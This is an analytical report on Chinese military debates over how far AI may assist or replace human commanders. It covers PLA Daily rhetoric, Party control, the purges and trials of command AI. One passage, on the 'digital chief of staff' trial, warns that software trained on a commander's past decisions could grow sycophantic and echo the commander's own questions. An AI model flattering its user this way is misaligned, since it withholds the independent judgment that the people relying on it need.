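Most of these arguments are not specific to any level of command. If only a human can bear responsibility for killing people, that applies to a single missile as much as to a campaign, so the argument from responsibility is in tension with dividing decisions between humans and machines by level. The New Year's Eve article, according to The Week, extends the argument to autonomous missile defence, where a human operator usually makes the final decision so that somebody is accountable. Yuan and colleagues had singled out that task for the machine in the same newspaper in 2019.

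A researcher writing for CSIS, a think tank in Washington, also argues that growing dependence on AI makes human involvement more important across the entire chain of command, not only near the top. In the researcher's view, AI can't reliably or safely complement people, let alone replace them, in understanding the strategic environment. Most PLA writers are less strict and are generally happy for AI to help strategic leaders.

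The argument about political aims fits the division between levels of command fairly well, because a decision to end a war usually involves more competing aims than a decision to intercept a missile. The argument about the harm from mistakes fits too, as Xu and Yang write that misjudgments in automated strategic decisions would have devastating results.

There is also a good reason that these PLA writers don't spell out, which is that armies can test low-level decisions much more easily. Suppose an army wants to be 95 per cent confident that a system makes a mistake in fewer than one decision in 100. It needs about 300 independent trials without a single mistake, because

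0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

An air-defence unit could test a program in 300 trials with simulated missiles and target drones, but there are too few wars to test a program that decides when to start or stop one. Wargames could provide enough trials, though they would test the program against their designers' idea of war.

Nobody has tested human leaders in this way either, and their record in starting wars isn't encouraging. But other people have long experience of how leaders go wrong, and have surrounded them with advisers, committees and rivals partly for that reason. This argument would apply even to the imaginary program that outplans every general, because a better model wouldn't remove the shortage of tests, and so it would be hard to know that the program was that good.

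### How often does PLA Daily make the claim?

Lim's counts, which cover January 2018 to June 2026, are the best available measure of how regularly the newspaper's writers insist on human authority. Lim selected roughly 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control from the full archive of more than 145,000, so many of the selected articles have nothing to do with AI.

Lim searched the full text of each article for Chinese terms for AI, command and Party control, then looked for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human the final decision or the responsibility for it, in words such as "the commander decides" or "humans bear final responsibility". Neither a human reader nor an automated classifier assigned the categories.

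| Articles in PLA Daily | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Linking AI to command | Not stated | Not stated | Roughly 3 times |
| Asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |

Lim emphasises the 3.4-fold rise in articles asserting the commander's authority, and concludes that enthusiasm for AI hasn't displaced the message about human command. The counts support that conclusion, but they give much less support to the idea that the newspaper has become more insistent. These articles made up about 4.7 per cent of all AI coverage in 2018 and 6.1 per cent in 2025. Articles that link AI to command are a more relevant baseline, since only they would normally discuss who decides. If those exactly tripled, the share asserting human authority grew by about 13 per cent (3.4 / 3).

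That is a small change for this method to detect. If the search had found 51 articles in 2018 instead of 45, their number would also have exactly tripled and their share wouldn't have changed. A keyword search could easily be off by six articles. It might count a report on American policy that mentions "human-in-the-loop" and miss an article by a Chinese author who makes the same point in unusual words. The phrase may also have become more fashionable among PLA writers, which would raise the count even if nobody had changed their mind.

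A count of assertions also can't show which reasons the authors gave. Lim finds from the articles themselves that the usual justification is strikingly professional rather than political, and emphasizes the commander's unique ability to bear risk and responsibility. If most of the 153 articles rely on that argument, better models would give their authors little reason to reconsider. If most instead object that AI is a black box and produces unoriginal plans, the same newspaper could print a rather different message within a few years, as models improve, without admitting it had been wrong.

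## How does Party control of the army affect who may decide?

Formally, in most PLA units, a Party committee makes major decisions as a group, and the commander leads the unit alongside a political officer of the same grade. "The human decides" could therefore refer to several people, although PLA Daily articles usually describe a single commander who makes the decision and answers for the result.

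### How a PLA unit decides

The PLA calls its system collective leadership by the Party committee, with a division of responsibility among the unit's leaders. A brigade's committee consists of senior officers and is normally led by the commander and the political commissar, who is responsible for loyalty, discipline, morale and Party work. The committee discusses major questions, including military ones, and decides them by majority vote. The commander then carries out the military decisions, and the commissar carries out the political ones. A company has a simpler version, with a Party branch and a political instructor.

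The Communists built this system from the late 1920s onwards, largely to keep the army from becoming any general's private force. Committee meetings take time, so PLA regulations let a unit's leaders act on their own in an emergency, as long as they report to the committee afterwards.

In a fast war, that exception might cover most of what a brigade does. A committee could keep some influence by meeting beforehand to set limits on a machine's targets, area and time, then leaving the commander to run the operation. This form of bounded delegation would fit Party rules quite well, though this is an inference from the rules rather than a known PLA procedure.

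The argument that only a human commander can bear responsibility fits less well with collective leadership. If nine committee members vote for a plan produced by a program and the plan fails, it is unclear under this argument which of them should answer for it. It is also unclear from the term "human-led" what happens if the commander wants to reject the plan and the commissar wants to accept it.

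### The chairman's final authority

Authority is much more personal at the top. China's 1982 constitution makes the chairman of the Central Military Commission responsible for its work, and the Party added this "chairman responsibility system" (军委主席负责制) to its own charter in 2017. Under this system, Xi Jinping commands the armed forces and decides all major military questions, while the commission's other members advise him and carry out his decisions. According to Lim, the commission's disciplinary regulations of late 2025 warn against failing to implement the system fully.

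The table applies these rules to the three levels of war, with a row for the person at the controls.

| Level | Who decides under Party rules | What "human-led" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Xi as chairman, with the Party leadership | Whether anyone can challenge his reading of the machine's advice |
| Campaign | The theatre command's Party committee, led by its commander and commissar | Which of them has the last word on a program's plan |
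| Tactical | The brigade's committee on major questions; its leaders alone in an emergency | How often a machine-speed battle counts as an emergency |
| A single weapon | An operator, within limits that superiors have set | Whether the operator may refuse, or only the commander |

PLA Daily rarely discusses human command in terms of Party control. In Lim's collection of articles, operational language about commanders and battlefields outnumbers language about Party control by well over 20 to one. Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio, because professional and political authority aren't separate in the PLA. An officer who defends the commander's right to decide may be defending it against political interference as well as algorithms.

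### Does AI move authority up or down?

Mayer asks whether authoritarian control will make the PLA less adaptable or encourage it to use AI to centralise authority. He reads the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* as favouring faster central decisions, which points towards centralisation. He adds that AI may let senior leaders monitor operations in detail and so tighten the Party's control. The opposite prediction is that battles will become too fast for senior leaders to direct, and they will have to delegate to people or machines lower down, even if they don't trust them.

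Both predictions can follow from the same technology. Suppose a theatre headquarters has six officers who can each make one decision every five minutes, or 72 an hour together. If 60 battalions each need a decision every 20 minutes, they need 180 an hour, so the headquarters can make 40 per cent of them and must leave the rest to the battalions. Software that cuts the time for each decision to one minute lets the headquarters make 360 an hour, enough to direct every battalion. But if the fighting also speeds up, so that each battalion needs a decision every two minutes, they need 1,800 an hour. The headquarters can then make only 20 per cent of the decisions, a smaller share than before it had the software.

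Two civilian scholars, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), give a technical reason to expect decentralisation at the lower levels. Their article in Peking University's journal of international politics describes older armies as trees that branch out from a command centre. Modern forces are networks, but they still depend on a few key nodes, such as early-warning aircraft, and an enemy who destroys enough of these can disable the whole force. A network of cheap, intelligent drones can keep working after losing some because the others take over. Jia and Wang expect AI to produce such networks at the campaign and tactical levels, while the military system as a whole still relies on command centres, bases, airfields and radar stations.

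This argument is about how machines connect and doesn't show that anyone's authority will change. A swarm with no central node could still carry out a single order from Beijing. Jia and Wang also cite research finding that, at the time, groups of drones fighting autonomously still needed decisions from people in crewed units. At the strategic level, they expect AI to assist human decisions, because disputes between great powers don't always reduce to games with clear rules.

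In a PLA Daily article on "precise command" (精确指挥) published on 21 June 2026, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao warn that commanders who pursue precision mechanically, or treat it as an absolute, risk misjudgments and rigid tactics. They argue that more data can create new kinds of uncertainty, so commanders must be able to act without waiting for complete information. They add that precise timetables are useful only if they suit the rhythm of the whole operation.

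Zhu and Cai want commanders to use technology to control the most important points and forces closely, without getting lost in local details or suppressing subordinates' initiative. They say that how closely a commander should direct a unit depends on the mission, the complexity of the battlefield and the subordinates' ability. A leadership that doubts its officers' competence, as the "five incapables" complaint implies, could cite the last condition to justify close control almost everywhere, which would undo much of the advice.

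Other PLA writings also support delegation, within limits. Pollpeter told Breaking Defense (2024) that the PLA's writings on informatization strongly favour pushing authority down to the lowest levels, but that whether this would happen in practice was open to debate. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*, an analysis of PLA training and doctrine, finds that the PLA highly values front-line commanders who can plan for themselves how to meet their superiors' objectives.

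A PLA Daily article of 18 October 2026 on "flexible command" calls for "dynamic authorisation" (动态授权), but on the premise that command stays centralised and unified. This presumably means that a headquarters would widen or narrow its subordinates' powers as the battle changes. If so, subordinates would hold authority that their superiors could withdraw. An officer who expects to lose it after one mistake may ask for instructions even when the rules don't require it, and would be in a particularly bad position if the link to headquarters were cut.

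The evidence that the Party distrusts delegation is more indirect. In a January speech that the Party journal *Qiushi* published in October, Xi complained that some directives "are not applied or are applied incorrectly", as ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) reports. But he was speaking about the whole Party, which has more than 100 million members, so the complaint doesn't show what he thinks about a battalion commander's freedom to choose a route.

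Distrust of officers could be a reason to delegate more to machines. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, published by the American research organisation NBR, suggests that if high-level corruption persists, the leadership could seek AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty. If a missile battery's software chose targets within limits set in Beijing, the leadership would not have to rely on the battery commander's loyalty for that choice. Officers between Beijing and the battery would lose authority both to the software and to whoever set its limits.

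Such a system would still depend on people to translate the leaders' wishes into settings and maintain the software, and a disloyal engineer could do more damage than a disloyal captain. Mayer also thinks that Chinese military AI may have to meet standards of political reliability, which could affect its training data or outputs. He infers this from the Party's leadership of the military and gives no example of such a system. If he is right, a program used to predict how an island's population would react to a landing might omit an answer that its designers considered politically unacceptable.

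### A commission of two

The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022. By the end of October 2026 it had two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. Wu (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*, that on 29 October the Party's Central Committee promoted Zhang to the Politburo, which had no PLA member at the time. ABC Color adds that the meeting's communiqué named nobody to fill the commission's vacancies.

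Zhang is a vice chairman of the commission and has spent most of his career in political work and discipline inspection. Lim writes that Zhang has never commanded troops in the field. UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*, which summarises a Japan Times report, says he was once a platoon commander. Both accounts can be true if he never led the platoon in combat, and a platoon command is in any case far junior to a theatre command.

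In January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. He adds that Liu's post was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution.

The purges also reached the political side of the army. Miao Hua, who had headed the Political Work Department, lost his Party and military posts in October 2025, and in August 2026 Lim found that a deputy director was running the department. So although the surviving general is a political officer, the purges were not simply a case of political officers displacing commanders.

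Lim thinks the commission can't function as a Party committee with only two members. Xi can still give orders under the chairman responsibility system, but he has almost nobody left on the commission to tell him that a program's forecast looks wrong, or that a plan that works on a computer would fail in a real beach landing.

### Can AI replace the missing commanders?

Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, sees a contradiction. PLA Daily has said for years that AI can't replace the commander, yet Xi has removed experienced commanders and invested heavily in military AI. Lim suggests that Xi may be betting on machines to make up for officers he doesn't trust.

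After studying thousands of Chinese military procurement requests, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul concluded in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that China's leaders may look to decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim finds almost no support for this idea in PLA Daily. If Xi does intend to use the systems this way, he would be imposing the idea on a military whose own newspaper has consistently rejected it.

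Lim also thinks bad data would probably make the substitution fail. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a strong reason to report what the leadership wants to hear. Programs that use readiness reports, supply figures and personnel records would then learn from false information and make it look certain.

Suppose ten brigades each have 100 amphibious vehicles, of which 60 work, but each brigade reports 90. A planning program counts 900 working vehicles from the reports and recommends a landing that needs 750, when the army really has 600. Buying more capable AI wouldn't solve the problem, because it would make the same recommendation from the same reports.

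Lim expects the damage to be much smaller in targeting and undersea tracking systems, which rely mainly on sensors. A ship's missile defence might therefore work well while the program advising on whether to start the war relied on invented figures. Reserving higher-level decisions for humans wouldn't protect the PLA from this, because those humans would be reading the program's advice.

PLA Daily often discusses data problems. Lim counted about 340 articles linking AI to training data or data quality, including nine in 2018 and 77 in 2025. Some are about enemy deception. A PLA Daily article from 1 April 2021 recalls that before the Normandy landings the Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area for every one to Normandy, and warns that machines will also become targets of false data. The newspaper also covers false reporting, but not how the purges contribute to bad data.

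The leadership clearly knows about the false reports. According to Lim, the disciplinary regulations of late 2025 also warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results".

### How strong is Lim's argument?

The contradiction is weaker than it appears, because "the commander" can mean the post or the person in it. The PLA Daily articles that Lim classed as affirming the commander's authority give a human the final decision or the responsibility for it, and a newly promoted general can fill that role as well as Zhang Youxia could. The purges conflict more directly with the argument that commanders supply judgment and originality, which depend on experience.

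Xi's motives are also an inference, because procurement requests show what the PLA wants to buy but not whether Xi wants those systems to replace generals. The PLA was pursuing AI for command years before Zhang Youxia fell from power, and it also had another reason to do so. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025), from an American think tank, argues that China has turned to wargaming platforms and predictive models as a substitute for combat experience. China fought its last major war, against Vietnam, in 1979, so the PLA would lack recent combat experience even if Xi had kept every general.

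PLA Daily's silence about the link between purges and bad data doesn't show what officers believe. Lim says this explicitly, and leaves open whether they have missed the link or can't publish it. He is right that an army can't work on a problem in its press if it can't name it there, but officers might still discuss it in classified reports or closed meetings, which a search of PLA Daily wouldn't find.

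Poor data may also have causes other than the purges. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, reports that Chinese experts worry about how the PLA collects, manages and analyses military data, and about its weak standards for testing. Even a brigade that reports honestly could feed a program bad data if its records are badly kept.

False reports would mislead a human staff too, so Lim's argument depends on AI making the problem worse. The most plausible reason it would is that an experienced general might know which brigades exaggerate and so discount their figures, while a program trained on those figures would not. But a program could also compare reports with other evidence. It should flag a brigade that claims 90 working vehicles but uses fuel and spare parts for only 60, unless the brigade has falsified those records too. Software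 might therefore help expose false reporting, if officers were willing to show Xi what it found.

### Other explanations for the purges

The Party's explanation is indiscipline. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports that Zhang Youxia was accused of disloyalty and forming factions before he was expelled from the Party and the military. Some analysts whom Lim cites think instead that he and Liu clashed with Xi over the pace of modernisation, because they doubted that the PLA could learn to fight jointly on a political timetable. Corruption, factional rivalry and a policy dispute could all have played a part, and none of these explanations depends on a plan to replace commanders with AI.

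Lim argued in August that Xi could rebuild the commission quickly, because it would take only one meeting of the Central Committee. The Committee met in October but added no new members to the commission, which supports Lim's claim that Xi is willing to tolerate the vacancies. Lim offers two explanations. Xi may accept some loss of readiness in exchange for loyalty, or he may regard the commission as increasingly ceremonial now that authority runs through him and his staff.

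Appointments lower down fit the second explanation somewhat better. Channel NewsAsia's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that newly promoted full generals have taken charge of key commands, although acting or unconfirmed officers appear to hold many other senior posts. A leader who didn't care about readiness would have less reason to fill the commands first. But Xi may also be short of candidates he trusts, or may be waiting for the Party congress in the second half of 2027, when the leadership is due for renewal.

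Three other writers in War on the Rocks, whose views Lim summarises, disagree about how long the damage will last. Rob Pierce thinks the system will always generate reasons to purge, and predicts scripted exercises and inflated readiness reports. Christopher Nye expects the destruction of officers' informal networks to deprive Xi of honest information when he makes decisions. Joel Wuthnow considers the disruption temporary and sees more danger in the late 2020s, when commanders with better credentials will have less standing to resist Xi's optimism about war. If Wuthnow is right, filling the commission's empty seats would restore much of its expertise, but its members would still be unable to tell Xi when he and the machine are both wrong.

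## What have Chinese trials of command AI tested?

The best-known Chinese trial of command AI took place in a simulated battalion headquarters. In April 2026, news outlets in several countries described a "digital chief of staff", a program that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had built to assist a battalion commander. Some headlines said it had beaten human officers. If so, the trial is an argument for replacing commanders at that level, but if the program only helped officers work faster, it is close to a working model of "human-led, machine-assisted" decision-making.

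### The digital chief of staff

CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) traces the story to a paper by a team under Bo Huang, published in the journal *Command Control & Simulation* on 12 March 2026. The program combines a large language model with a battlefield map that is updated as reports come in, according to La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026). It looks for "critical information requirements", the unknowns that could decide an operation. During a landing, a commander may have hundreds of reports about the enemy, and the program is supposed to identify the crucial information they lack.

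Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* gives the fullest account of the test. The team used a simulated beach assault, of the kind a war over Taiwan might involve, and five officers with an average of 12 years' service and a background in amphibious warfare research. When an enemy armoured battalion began to move, the program checked the movement against military doctrine and found that nobody had located the enemy's reserves, which might be waiting in ambush. Within seconds it proposed sending reconnaissance units to look for them.

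In American doctrine, commanders choose their own critical information requirements, because deciding what one needs to know is a large part of understanding a battle. A program that chooses them directs the commander's attention even if it never gives an order. A prompt could help an officer who had forgotten the reserves, but an officer who has come to rely on prompts may assume that there is nothing to worry about when none appears.

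### Did the program beat the officers or help them?

The accounts agree on the figure of 43 per cent but not on what it measures. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the AI made decisions 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders, as does the Ukrainian outlet Focus. Digi24 and CW Pakistan say in their headlines that the AI beat humans, but their articles describe a command team that acted 43 per cent faster than before. The number of outlets carrying each version doesn't show which is right, because most were retelling one story in the South China Morning Post.

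The second version is more likely to be right, because the 43 per cent refers to the whole decision cycle, which ends when somebody acts. A program that finds gaps in the commander's information doesn't complete that cycle by itself, so the natural comparison is between a headquarters with the program and one without it.

The researchers probably did hold some kind of contest, since Digi24 reports that they pitted the AI against the five officers, but it may have involved a different task. La República reports that the program retrieved key data with over 90 per cent accuracy when communications broke down, and that it outperformed both human operators and conventional software. The program may therefore have beaten people at finding information and helped them to decide sooner. This explanation fits most of the reports, though only the paper's definition of the 43 per cent could confirm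 it.

The 43 per cent figure could also refer to either a cut in the time per decision or a rise in the number of decisions per hour. A ten-minute decision would take 5.7 minutes in the first case and about seven minutes (10 / 1.43) in the second. According to La República, the response time fell by almost half, which fits the first meaning better.

Reporters may have mistranslated what the 90 per cent figure measures. Most accounts treat it as a measure of how well the program remembered vital facts while jamming cut off new ones. The Defense Post calls it accuracy in identifying relevant information. "Recall" is also a technical term for the share of relevant items that a search finds, and reporters quite possibly took it to mean memory. If so, the figure is incomplete without the number of false alarms. For example, if a battle contains 20 important gaps and the program finds 18 of them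 but flags 100 items in all, its recall is 90 per cent, but the commander still has to read 82 useless warnings.

On the likelier reading, the trial fits the "human-led, machine-assisted" formula well, because the program only advised at the tactical level, where Yuan and colleagues would have let it decide. Digi24 and Focus write that it "recommended" the reconnaissance, so the commander could presumably have refused. La República writes that it assigned the units, which would be an order. None of these accounts describes an officer rejecting the program's advice, so there is no evidence about how the arrangement works when human and machine disagree.

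### Five officers and one landing

Even if the speed gain is real, five people is a very small sample. If each officer worked alone, with and without the program, and all five were faster with it, that result would occur by chance only once in 32 times (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). But if the five worked together as one headquarters, the sample is a single team. The order of the runs also matters, because officers who had already played the landing once would be quicker the second time and would know where the reserves were.

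Faster decisions also aren't necessarily better, and the press accounts give no figures on how many of the decisions were good or whether the landing succeeded more often. Even a sensible-sounding decision, such as sending scouts to look for hidden reserves, has a drawback, because a battalion has few scouts and they can't look for anything else in the meantime.

The researchers acknowledge a cold-start problem. The program uses a commander's past decisions as a reference, so it has no reference for a commander who is new or whose decisions nobody recorded. Focus adds that the team trained the program for coasts and has not tested it in cities or mountains. After invading an island, the PLA would soon be fighting in both.

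Learning from past decisions could also encourage the sycophancy that PLA Daily warned about, a warning Liu reported two months later. A program that has learned what a commander usually asks may raise the questions that the commander would have asked anyway. The program also works worst for new commanders, who most need a good chief of staff.

### Has the PLA deployed it?

The South China Morning Post's opening lines, which survive in 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, describe the AI as "reportedly deployed". CW Pakistan claims more specifically that the team embedded the program in a command information platform capable of supporting battalion operations. That platform could be in a field headquarters or on a university's test system, and the accounts name no battalion that uses it. More generally, NBR finds that outsiders lack the reliable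 information needed to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

An earlier story from the same Hong Kong newspaper is another good reason to treat "deployed" as unproven, although it doesn't discredit the later report. In January 2024 the newspaper used a paper from the same journal to report that a military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, including one from the technology company Baidu. Baidu's shares fell 11.5 per cent in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the story completely misrepresented a vague and badly written paper, which contained neither a military AI nor an experiment on Baidu's model.

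### The AI that played supreme commander

An earlier experiment gave a program far more authority, with supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. Chen reported in 2024, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, that a team under the senior engineer Jia Chenxing ran the experiment at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. The designers modelled the program on human commanders, including their experience, habits of thought, personalities and flaws, and confined it to the laboratory.

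The other press coverage adds little independent confirmation, because it relies on the same paper. It does report a practical motive. According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*, too few human commanders were available to take part in the simulations. War games are most useful when staffs can repeat them with small changes, but 1,000 runs at three hours each would take a general 375 eight-hour days. A program that imitates the general can do them overnight. If it also imitates the general's flaws, the runs will show which plans work only if nobody makes a mistake.

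Chen explains the AI's confinement to the laboratory by the principle that "the Party commands the gun", under which only the Central Military Commission can mobilise the PLA. A simulation doesn't mobilise any forces, so it can't break this rule. But the principle is about which organisation commands the army, and it would also forbid a human general to start a war on his own authority. It doesn't obviously forbid the commission to let a program it controls make some decisions. The requirement that a human must decide is a separate rule, and the two coincide only as long as the Party wants humans to decide.

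Simulated command is also less separate from real command than it seems. If the program wins 700 of 1,000 games when it lands in the south and 400 of 1,000 when it lands in the north, a planning staff will probably take that result to its real commander. The commander still makes the decision, but the main argument for it comes from the simulation. The strength of that argument depends on how closely the game resembles a war. Defense One (2025) makes this point about "War Skull", another PLA war-gaming system, whose second generation dates from 2020. It can adapt its strategy to different opponents, but its use in real combat remains uncertain because it may behave unpredictably in complex situations.

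### Exercises with real troops

Some recent systems work with soldiers and equipment. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (张, 李 and 毛, 2026), a PLA Daily report of 16 October 2026, describes a training system used by a brigade of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. The system copies the movements of live troops into a virtual battlefield, where an AI plays the enemy.

In the exercise the reporters watched, an unidentified aircraft approached the brigade's position at a height of 1,000 metres. An operator combined the data on a screen. The commander judged the threat to be high, put a combat unit on its top level of alert, and ordered it to jam the aircraft. The exercise directors announced that the jamming had failed. As the drone closed from five kilometres to one, a vehicle's sight locked on to it and the system corrected the aim for wind, humidity and the target's movement.

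The task was air defence, one of those that Yuan and colleagues would most readily hand to a machine. Seven years later, in an exercise the brigade wanted to show off, an officer still classified the target and gave the orders, while the software did the calculations. This example covers only one brigade, and a newspaper that insists on human command might well choose to report such a scene.

The same system also grades the troops, which could subtly affect who decides. 张 and colleagues write that officers used to score exercises partly by impression, whereas the software now shows which squad reacted slowly and where coordination broke down. Reaction time is easier to measure than the value of pausing to check for an airliner. If the grades reward speed, officers may learn to approve whatever the software suggests, even with no change to the rules on human control.

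Norinco, a state arms maker, has gone further towards automating strikes. *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes a PLA exercise in which the company's Intelligent Precision Strike System sent out drones, modelled the battlefield from their data, tracked targets, devised strike plans, passed firing information to the weapons and carried out follow-up strikes. Their summary doesn't specify whether a person approved the initial or follow-up strikes.

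In *Aiwu Large Model+*, Cui, Gao and colleagues at the People's Armed Police Engineering University present a language-model system for command. They report that it is good at understanding military terms and handling several kinds of input. They also extend it to pass instructions to crewed and uncrewed platforms. Testing whether the system understands orders does not establish whether it should choose them.

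| System | Level | What the AI did | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital chief of staff | Tactical, in simulation | Advised on missing information | Presumably the battalion commander |
| War-game commander | Supreme command, in simulation | Decided | Presumably only the people running the game |
| Rocket Force training system | Tactical, with live troops | Played the enemy, corrected the aim, graded the troops | The commander gave the orders |
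| Norinco strike system | Tactical, in an exercise | Planned strikes and carried out follow-up strikes | Not specified |
| Aiwu Large Model+ | Not specified | Interpreted military language and passed on instructions | Not specified |

The program with the most authority had no real forces to command, as expected under the "human-led, machine-assisted" formula. The Norinco system could most easily conflict with that formula, and it is also the system for which the least public information is available about the human's role.

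### What Chinese experts think is missing

Sam Bresnick's 2024 study for CSET collected 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, of which 59 discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote another 16. The American military also faces some of these obstacles, such as cyber security, keeping communications working in a major war and building AI that people can trust. Others may be more specific to China, including a lack of high-end sensors and the data and testing problems already mentioned.

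Many of the authors didn't want the PLA to use AI that wasn't trustworthy enough. They worried that it could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on friendly forces. This goes against a common American view that Chinese strategists are uncritically enthusiastic about AI.

Bresnick's method could overstate or understate the PLA's weaknesses. He counted recommendations for future work as evidence of present weaknesses, because criticising the PLA openly can damage a career. But an engineer who recommends better sensors may just want a grant to build them, and censorship and self-censorship probably kept some complaints out of the journals.

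His articles also end a month after the release of ChatGPT, and the PLA has since tried to buy a great deal of AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers its procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 in areas such as command, intelligence and targeting. A request for a system often suggests that the PLA doesn't yet have it. Recorded Future (2025) judges that the PLA and the defence industry are probably favouring specialised models for intelligence work because they have seen the limits of general-purpose ones.

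Standards have improved a little. In November 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control issued *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025), which gives designers of AI war games a common specification. It comes from a professional society and covers only war games, not the systems a brigade would use in war.

Data remain a problem even without the false reporting that worries Lim. *指控领域数据中台的大语言模型应用设计* (2026), an engineering paper on language models for command, says that command data are fragmented and that the platforms meant to pool them still do little to speed up decisions. *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain*, on teaching software to pick out names and terms in reports, calls the shortage of well-labelled military data a persistent limitation. A digital chief of staff has to pick out such names and terms to notice that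 a report is missing.

In August 2026 the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported on an article in *China Military Science* by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wants the PLA to gather huge amounts of combat data, use algorithms to produce the best plans and use AI to automate decisions in real time. The second and third steps require the data, and in 2026 gathering it was still a recommendation.

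### Equipment that troops don't trust

On 18 May 2026, PLA Daily complained that people and equipment work together poorly in some units. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reports that the article blamed a lack of trust in the systems and weak coordination between operators and technology. It said some units had not properly studied how their new equipment works, while others treated it as "treasure" and kept it in storage. The article warned that even advanced weapons are only cold lumps of steel if people can't use them, and urged commanders to try them out boldly.

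PLA Daily named no units and did not indicate how common the problem is. Its complaint was also about new equipment in general, much of it uncrewed or intelligent, rather than command software in particular. Still, the NUDT trial could hardly have detected such a problem. It used five officers with research experience and was run by the program's own designers, so the officers were always going to use the program, whereas a battalion commander who has to account for every damaged item may prefer to leave it unused.

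The newspaper treats distrust mainly as a failure of training. Many of the papers in Bresnick's study describe military AI as not yet reliable enough to trust, which suggests that the troops' distrust may be justified. Both explanations could be right, but for different units. An officer who has found that a system misreads radar tracks has a good reason not to use it, unlike one who has never tried it. Pressure to be bold would push both officers to use it.

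## Does the division match China's positions on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch?

China has also described the human role in war to other governments, at the United Nations and in meetings with American presidents. Unlike a signed article in PLA Daily, these statements commit the state. They mostly cover single weapons and the nuclear decision, the two ends of Yuan Yun's scheme, and hardly cover the campaign level in between.

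### Five characteristics at once

Governments discuss lethal autonomous weapons in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a result. China proposes banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. As Gerald Mako explains in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a Chinese working paper of 2022 gives the unacceptable kind five characteristics. China had already listed them in 2018, with roughly these explanations:

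1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough of a charge to kill.
2. Full autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effects: it kills and maims whatever the conditions or the target.
5. Uncontrolled evolution: it learns from its surroundings and extends its own functions beyond what people expected.

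On Mako's reading, the ban covers only weapons that have all five characteristics. A lethal weapon can have any of 16 combinations of the other four, and China would ban only one of them. A supervised weapon would fall outside the ban, because a weapon that an operator can control lacks the second characteristic, and one that the operator can call off lacks the third. On-the-loop command would therefore stay lawful, however many targets the machine chose by itself.

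A loitering munition might circle over an area for an hour, look for air-defence radars and dive on the first one it recognises. Nobody approves the target, but an operator can recall the munition until its final dive. The last column of the table covers the case where the enemy jams the operator's link to the munition.

| Characteristic | With a working link | With the link jammed |
|---|---|---|
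| Lethal | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the task | No, the operator can recall it | Arguably yes |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes, until the link returns |
| Indiscriminate | No, it attacks only what it takes for a radar | No |
| Evolves beyond expectations | No, its software is fixed | No |
| Covered by the ban? | No, it has one of five | No, it has at most three of five |

The ban doesn't cover the munition, even when nobody can recall it. It also wouldn't cover the "lone wolf" drones that Hao and colleagues want soldiers to hide in an expected conflict area, as long as the drones were somewhat selective in their targeting and didn't modify their own behaviour.

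Mako calls China's line "remarkably narrow" and its position comfortable and low-risk. He points out that a weapon could fall outside the ban and still fail to tell civilians from soldiers. The fourth characteristic makes the problem worse. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so any weapon that met all five conditions would be unlawful even without a new treaty. Commanders are also unlikely to want a weapon that attacks anything, can't be stopped and might turn on their own troops.

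The best defence of the Chinese position rests on its second tier. The 2022 paper allows acceptable weapons a high degree of autonomy, but they must always remain under human control, which includes people being able to suspend them at any time. Read literally, this would rule out both the jammed munition and a hidden drone that nobody can contact. A PLA unit that took the rule seriously would have to decide what a weapon does when its link fails, which the articles on on-the-loop command leave open. It might argue that limits on time and area are themselves a form of human control, and China's wording doesn't clearly rule that out.

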